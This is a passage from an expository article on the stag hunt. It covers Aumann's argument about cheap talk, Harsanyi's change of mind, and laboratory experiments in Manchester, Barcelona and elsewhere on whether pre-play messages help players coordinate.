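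The same is true for any reduction between 1 and 2. With a reduction of exactly 1, a hare hunter gets 7 whatever the other hunter does, as in the version Skyrms describes, and so has nothing to gain by lying. Clark and colleagues used this difference between the two kinds of stag hunt to test Aumann's argument in the laboratory.

Aumann's argument therefore depends on what a player gains when the other player changes actions, which neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria takes into account.

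### The postscript and Harsanyi's change of mind

Harsanyi and Selten discussed Aumann's argument in the postscript to their 1988 book, before he published it in 1990. They accepted that free communication might not bring players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Anyone who considered payoff dominance essential to rational play would, in their words, have to "explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality".

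This weakened the argument from tacit bargaining, because if the hunters could not persuade each other to hunt stag by talking, they could not reach that outcome by imagining the conversation. Payoff dominance became a separate assumption that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. Gold and Colman object that such an assumption does not explain the choice. They add that Harsanyi and Selten themselves considered it an unsatisfactory, temporary solution.

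Harsanyi later gave up payoff dominance as a selection criterion. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, quotes him as writing that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria". Gold and Colman trace the change to a footnote in Harsanyi (1995), *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. The theory in that article measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, estimates from this how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one.

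Aumann's argument alone does not justify such a general change. A theory that used only risk dominance would also select hare in the altered game above, where the argument gives no reason to doubt that the hunters could talk each other into hunting stag. Even in Aumann's own game, the argument shows only that talk does not change the hunters' beliefs, not what those beliefs should be. The case for hunting hare has to come from elsewhere, for example from the work on global games.

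### Deciding before or after speaking

In *Communication, Coordination, and Nash Equilibrium* (1988), Joseph Farrell questioned Aumann's account of the speaker. He found Aumann's argument compelling if a player decides on a move before choosing a message, but thought matters were "rather unclear" if the message comes first.

Farrell's reply rejects Aumann's assumption that the speaker may already be committed to hare. Suppose a hunter who has not yet decided says "stag" and is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will respond by hunting stag. He then does best to hunt stag too, because lying to a hunter who believes him would bring 8 instead of 9.

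However, the reply works only if the speaker expects the listener to believe him. A speaker who expects to be ignored can say "stag" and then hunt hare, and a listener who anticipates this is right to ignore him. Trust and distrust can each be self-confirming. The order of the speaker's decisions also changes neither the payoffs nor the message the listener hears, so it can matter only through what the listener believes about the speaker's thinking.

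Differences between hunters can restore Aumann's assumption. Suppose some hunters are so bad at hunting stag that they always do better with hare, and the listener cannot tell who they are. They intend to hunt hare before they say anything, but they still want the other hunter to choose stag, so they say "stag" like everyone else. Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris studied communication with this kind of private information in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (2002). When a listener chooses between two actions and every type of speaker wants the same choice, cheap talk cannot reveal the speaker's type. A listener who thinks bad stag hunters are rare may still hunt stag, but would do so without the message.

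### Two tests of a message

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguished two properties that can make a statement of intention credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

| Message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
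| "I'm going to that restaurant", when two people only want to eat together | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll hunt stag", in Aumann's game | Yes | No |
| "I'll hunt stag", in the altered game | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll cooperate", in a prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Farrell and Rabin consider a message with both properties highly credible. Players could still ignore it without contradicting themselves, because speakers who expect to be ignored may as well talk nonsense, and listeners are right to ignore nonsense. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

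In Aumann's game, that question gives the listener a reason to doubt the message. Farrell and Rabin "see the force" of his argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring the hunters to the stag. They accept that the message is not self-signalling but deny that it must therefore be useless.

They support this suspicion with a comparison to price-fixing. Suppose one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices. The proposal can be self-committing if each firm expects the other to end the arrangement after any cheating. It is usually not self-signalling, because even a firm that plans to cheat wants its rival to cut output. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support this. The comparison is imperfect because firms that meet repeatedly can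 punish cheating, while Aumann's hunters meet only once.

In Andreas Blume's *Communication, Risk and Efficiency in Games* (1998), whether talk can secure the stag outcome depends on how risky that outcome is. As Charness summarises the result, effective communication by one player can be stable if the risk is low enough. Messages can therefore sometimes be informative even when the speaker wants the same response whatever he plans to do. The result is less encouraging for Aumann's game, where the threshold is 7/8, than for a stag hunt with a lower threshold.

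### Honesty and limited reasoning

Aumann's second step also assumes that a hunter who intends to hunt hare has no objection to lying. In *Language, Meaning, and Games* (2008), Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull gave players a preference for honesty that affects their choice only when two options bring the same material payoff.

Even a slight preference for honesty can matter. Imagine a population in which everyone hunts hare and ignores messages. Saying "stag" brings no advantage, so hunters who slightly prefer honesty say "hare". Suppose a few newcomers say "stag" and hunt stag only with others who say it. They get 9 when they meet each other and 7 when they meet anyone else, so they do better than the rest of the population. Someone who copied their message but hunted hare would get only 8 when meeting them. Demichelis and Weibull proved that in a broad class of symmetric coordination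 games, only the outcome with the highest payoff is evolutionarily stable under these assumptions.

Yuval Heller's 2014 comment on their article showed that the result holds only if players always put material payoff ahead of honesty, however small the difference in payoff. A slight aversion to lying is not enough by itself if players can trade it off against material gains.

In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and Robert Östling instead limited how far players reason about one another. In their model, some listeners take a message at face value. A speaker who expects to meet such a listener does best to say "stag" and then hunt it, because he gets 9 that way and only 8 by lying. Listeners who expect speakers to reason like this have grounds to believe them. Aumann's third step, in which the listener concludes that the message is uninformative, therefore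 fails in this model. Ellingsen and Östling found that communication helps players coordinate in games such as the stag hunt but can make coordination harder in some other games.

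## What people do in experiments, with and without messages

Economists have tested these arguments by having people play stag hunts for points that convert into money. Participants usually choose between neutral labels, such as 1 and 2, and change partners from round to round, so each round is close to a single game between strangers.

### Play without messages

Later experimenters often copied a game from *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992). Two stag hunters get 1,000 points each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter gets 800 whatever the other does, so the threshold belief is 4/5. Without messages, players chose stag 28 percent of the time in the first 11 rounds, and in the last 11 no pair hunted stag together. *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), by the same economists, had already reported that players did not always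 reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The payoffs from a dominated action, which no rational player would choose, could affect which equilibrium they reached.

In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) pooled ten experiments without messages, covering 33 games and about 2,500 people. In the average session, the share of players choosing stag fell from 61 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the last. But in 18 percent of sessions, at least 80 percent of players were still choosing stag at the end.

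### How payoffs change the share of stag

Part of this variation comes from the payoffs. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had 70 students at Brown University play 16 stag hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds. A joint stag hunt always paid 90 and a joint hare hunt 60, while the other two payoffs varied. Six of the games came out as follows:

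| Lone stag hunter gets | Hare hunter gets if the other hunts stag | Threshold belief | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

Players generally chose stag more often when the threshold was lower, and this pattern grew stronger with experience. But their behaviour did not switch at one half, where risk dominance switches from stag to hare. In the last round, half of them chose stag at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 40 percent at 0.47, where stag risk-dominates. Results also diverged between sessions with identical payoffs. At a threshold of 0.43, the share choosing stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. In the experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects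 Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the participants chose the action that both payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain these results. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances of winning a $35 prize, with each extra point raising the chance by the same amount. Under expected utility theory, even a risk-averse player paid this way should behave as if risk-neutral. By the last round, these students' choices did not differ significantly from those of students paid in money.

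The setting mattered more. Students who played one of the games in each round chose stag much more often than those who played all 16. In one of the two games tested this way, the share choosing stag grew with experience even though hare was risk-dominant.

The size of the mutual gain may also matter, even when the threshold stays the same. Silva discusses two games from a 2022 experiment by Kendall, both with a threshold of about 0.54. On a scale where a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a joint stag hunt pays 100, a joint hare hunt paid about 93 in one game and 15 in the other. After 75 rounds, 50 percent of players chose stag in the game where the gain over hare was small, and 88 percent in the game where it was large. Players had the same best reply to every belief in both games, so risk dominance gives the same prediction for both. The evidence is thin because the game with the small gain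 had only four sessions. One ended with everyone choosing stag, one with almost everyone choosing hare, and two with a roughly even split.

### Two-way announcements in Manchester

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument that the message "stag" conveys no information when even a player who plans to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester. They ran four sessions in 1994 and four more in 1996 to check the results. Each person played ten rounds by computer, always against someone new. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", saw each other's announcement, and then chose freely.

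Half of the sessions used Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, where a hare hunter gets 800 whatever the other player does and so has nothing to gain by lying. The other half used payoffs to which Aumann's argument applies. Each player got 1,000 if both hunted stag and 700 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 900 and the stag hunter got nothing.

| | Cooper and colleagues' payoffs | Aumann-type payoffs |
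|---|---|---|
| Threshold belief | 4/5 | 7/8 |
| Both hunt stag, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunt stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Mismatches, without messages | 30% | 27% |
| Mismatches, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Announcements of stag | 85.5% | 81% |
| Stag choices after both announced stag | 96.3% | 49.6% |

Players announced stag about equally often in both games, but with Aumann-type payoffs they often went on to hunt hare. When both players announced stag, both kept their word on only 32 of 130 occasions in that game, compared with 137 of 148 with Cooper and colleagues' payoffs. People broke agreements so often under the Aumann-type payoffs that the most profitable policy was to announce stag and then hunt hare. The frequencies in the table imply that talk slightly lowered average earnings in that game, from 649 points a round to 638, because players lost more from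 the extra mismatches than they gained from the extra joint stag hunts.

The messages still raised the share of stag choices under Aumann-type payoffs from 19 to 42 percent. Among players who had received a "stag" announcement, 50 percent of those who had also announced stag chose it, compared with 30 percent of those who had announced hare. An announcement therefore gave some evidence of what a player would do, though far too little to justify hunting stag.

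The comparison has a weakness, because the two games differ in their thresholds as well as in the incentive to lie. Someone who thinks an agreement has an 85 percent chance of holding should hunt stag under Cooper and colleagues' payoffs and hare under the Aumann-type ones, even if the messages are equally believable. The similar results without messages do not rule out an effect of the thresholds, because players then had so little reason to expect stag that a small difference in thresholds would hardly show. A cleaner test would compare Aumann's game with the altered version described earlier, which has the same threshold but no incentive to lie.

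Clark and colleagues ran two further sessions with a game in which a hare hunter earns more if the other player hunts hare too. A joint stag hunt still paid 1,000, but a joint hare hunt paid 900 and a hare hunter got only 700 if the other hunted stag. Hunting stag was therefore the better choice only if the other player was more than 3/4 likely to hunt stag. Without messages, nobody chose stag after the sixth round. With messages, players mostly told the truth, and when both announced stag they kept the agreement on 18 of 25 occasions. But only about half of the announcements were for stag, and most pairs ended up hunting hare.

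Many players used the messages to secure the 900. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how people responded, announcing hare was more profitable, and would have remained so as long as a joint hare hunt paid more than about 850. Believable messages help players coordinate, but players may use them to coordinate on the safer outcome.

### One-way messages in Barcelona

Charness obtained very different results in Barcelona with payoffs to which Aumann's argument applies. In each of ten rounds, one player in each pair was chosen at random to be the sender. The sender marked A or B on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play". The receiver saw the slip, and then both players chose. Partners changed at random within groups of six, but participants were not told about the groups.

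Players got 90 pesetas each if both hunted stag and 70 each if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, the hare hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, so the thresholds were 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. Charness gives the middle threshold as 5/6, but the payoffs imply 6/7. The version in which a lone stag hunter got 0 is Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten.

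Without messages, players chose stag 35 percent of the time. With messages, 95 percent of senders wrote "stag", and 94 percent of receivers who read it hunted stag. Both players hunted stag in 86 percent of pairs. This share was nearly the same in every version, at 84, 88 and 86 percent from the lowest threshold to the highest. Charness found this surprising because Blume's theoretical result suggests that talk should work better when stag is less risky.

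One possible explanation is that people feel bound by a written promise. To test this, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 90 and mutual defection 70. If only one player defected, the defector got 120 and the cooperator got 10. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases but kept the promise in only 7 of those 71, and only 6 of the receivers cooperated.

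The prisoner's dilemma control shows that a written message does not secure cooperation by itself, but honesty may still have mattered in the stag hunt. Breaking a promise to a trusting partner gained a player 30 pesetas in the prisoner's dilemma and lost them 10 in the stag hunt. A mild dislike of lying could therefore be too weak to matter in the prisoner's dilemma and still reassure a nervous player in the stag hunt. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* also suggests that honesty plays a role, since putting players under oath made senders more truthful and receivers more trusting, and raised coordination by nearly 50 percent.

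### Acting before writing

Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that Aumann's argument is stronger when the speaker has already decided what to do. Senders filled in their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this. The experiment used the version with a threshold of 6/7.

Senders still wrote "stag" 82 percent of the time, but stag play after that message fell to 52 percent, according to Charness's text. The counts in the article's tables give 83 of 147 receivers, or 56 percent. Of the six groups, two played almost entirely stag, two soon played almost entirely hare, and two remained mixed.

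These sessions come close to the situation Aumann described, because the senders had already chosen when they wrote their messages. Of the 95 senders who had chosen hare, 63 wrote "stag" and 32 told the truth. Almost all of those who had chosen stag said so. Overall, 47 percent of senders had chosen stag, compared with 57 percent of those who wrote "stag". Stag would have been the better reply to that message only if fewer than about 15 percent of the senders who chose hare had lied, but two-thirds did.

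Reversing the order clearly reduced coordination, but it is less certain whether the messages still helped at all. Both players hunted stag in 38 percent of pairs when the sender acted first, compared with 13 percent without messages in the same version of the game. This difference is not significant in a cautious test that counts each group of six as one observation, but with only six groups the test could easily miss a real effect.

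### Why the two cities differed

With messages, pairs facing Aumann-type payoffs hunted stag together 18.5 percent of the time in Manchester and 86 percent in Barcelona. Charness therefore ran the Barcelona procedure with the payoffs from the earlier studies.

| Payoffs | Procedure | Both hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-type, Manchester | Two-way, computer (Clark and colleagues) | 18.5% |
| Aumann-type, Manchester | One-way, paper (Charness) | 84% |
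| Cooper and colleagues' | Two-way (Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds) | 90% |
| Cooper and colleagues' | One-way (Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds) | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues' | Two-way, computer (Clark and colleagues) | 70% |
| Cooper and colleagues' | One-way, paper (Charness) | 72% |

The payoffs cannot explain the gap, since the Manchester payoffs produced 84 percent in Barcelona. Two-way messages are not worse in general, because Cooper and colleagues had more success with them than with one-way messages, but they might be worse under Aumann-type payoffs. Charness suggests that two simultaneous announcements are harder to interpret under those payoffs, and that people may take a handwritten message more seriously than one on a screen.

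The participants may also have differed from the start. Without messages, players in Barcelona chose stag 29 percent of the time with Aumann's payoffs, compared with 19 percent for the similar game in Manchester. The groups in Barcelona were also so small that the same two people met about twice on average, which could have helped trust to spread, while in Manchester nobody met the same opponent twice.

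Later experiments help explain why results vary, but do not separate these causes. Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, found that most players announced stag and hunted it if the other player announced it too, while a significant minority lied. Some of the sessions with liars ended with players announcing stag and hunting hare. A few people can therefore change the outcome of a whole session, which makes comparisons between small numbers of sessions unreliable.

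Burton and Sefton (2004), in *Risk, pre-play communication and equilibrium*, studied the effect of risk in a game with three actions and only one equilibrium, so players did not have to choose between equilibria. When they could not communicate, more than 80 percent still avoided the equilibrium action and played safe. Many more played the equilibrium action when it was less risky. Fear of what the other player might do can therefore keep people from an efficient outcome even when it is the only equilibrium.

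In McDaniel (2011), *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, one player knew whether the pair faced a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the other knew only the odds. Talk benefited the informed player only in the less risky of two versions of the stag hunt. But that version also removed the hare hunter's incentive to lie, so, as with the Manchester comparison, we can't tell which difference mattered.

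Players may not even need to send the message. In *Experimental Evidence on Forward Induction*, Blume, Kriss and Weber made messages optional and charged for them. Even a small charge made players send far fewer messages, yet they could coordinate on the efficient outcome about as often as when messages were free. The researchers' preferred explanation is forward induction, in which players infer each other's plans from options they passed up, such as paying for a message.

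### What the data can show about rational players

Aumann's argument is about ideally rational players who each know that the other is rational. The participants in Barcelona may have trusted messages because they expected ordinary people to be honest, or because they hadn't thought through the incentive to lie. Neither their success nor the broken agreements in Manchester show whether the argument is correct.

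One premise of Aumann's argument, which experiments can test, is that hare hunters will say "stag" if they gain from being believed. In Charness's sessions with Aumann-type payoffs where the message came first, 32 of the 43 senders who hunted hare had written "stag". With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, where hare hunters gained nothing from being believed, only 3 of 23 had. People respond to the incentive that Aumann identified, but a sizeable minority tell the truth despite it.

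These results also help show what a rational player should do when the others are ordinary people. In the Barcelona sessions with Aumann's exact payoffs, senders who wrote "stag" hunted it 79 times out of 89, or 89 percent of the time, just above the 7/8 threshold at which stag becomes the better choice. A receiver who read "stag" could expect about 80 pesetas from stag and 79 from hare. In Manchester, where only half of the players kept to an agreement, hare was the better choice by the same reasoning. A rational player who knew these figures would therefore choose stag in Barcelona and hare in Manchester. Harsanyi and Selten's theory cannot take the figures into account, because it bases its recommendation only on the structure of the game.
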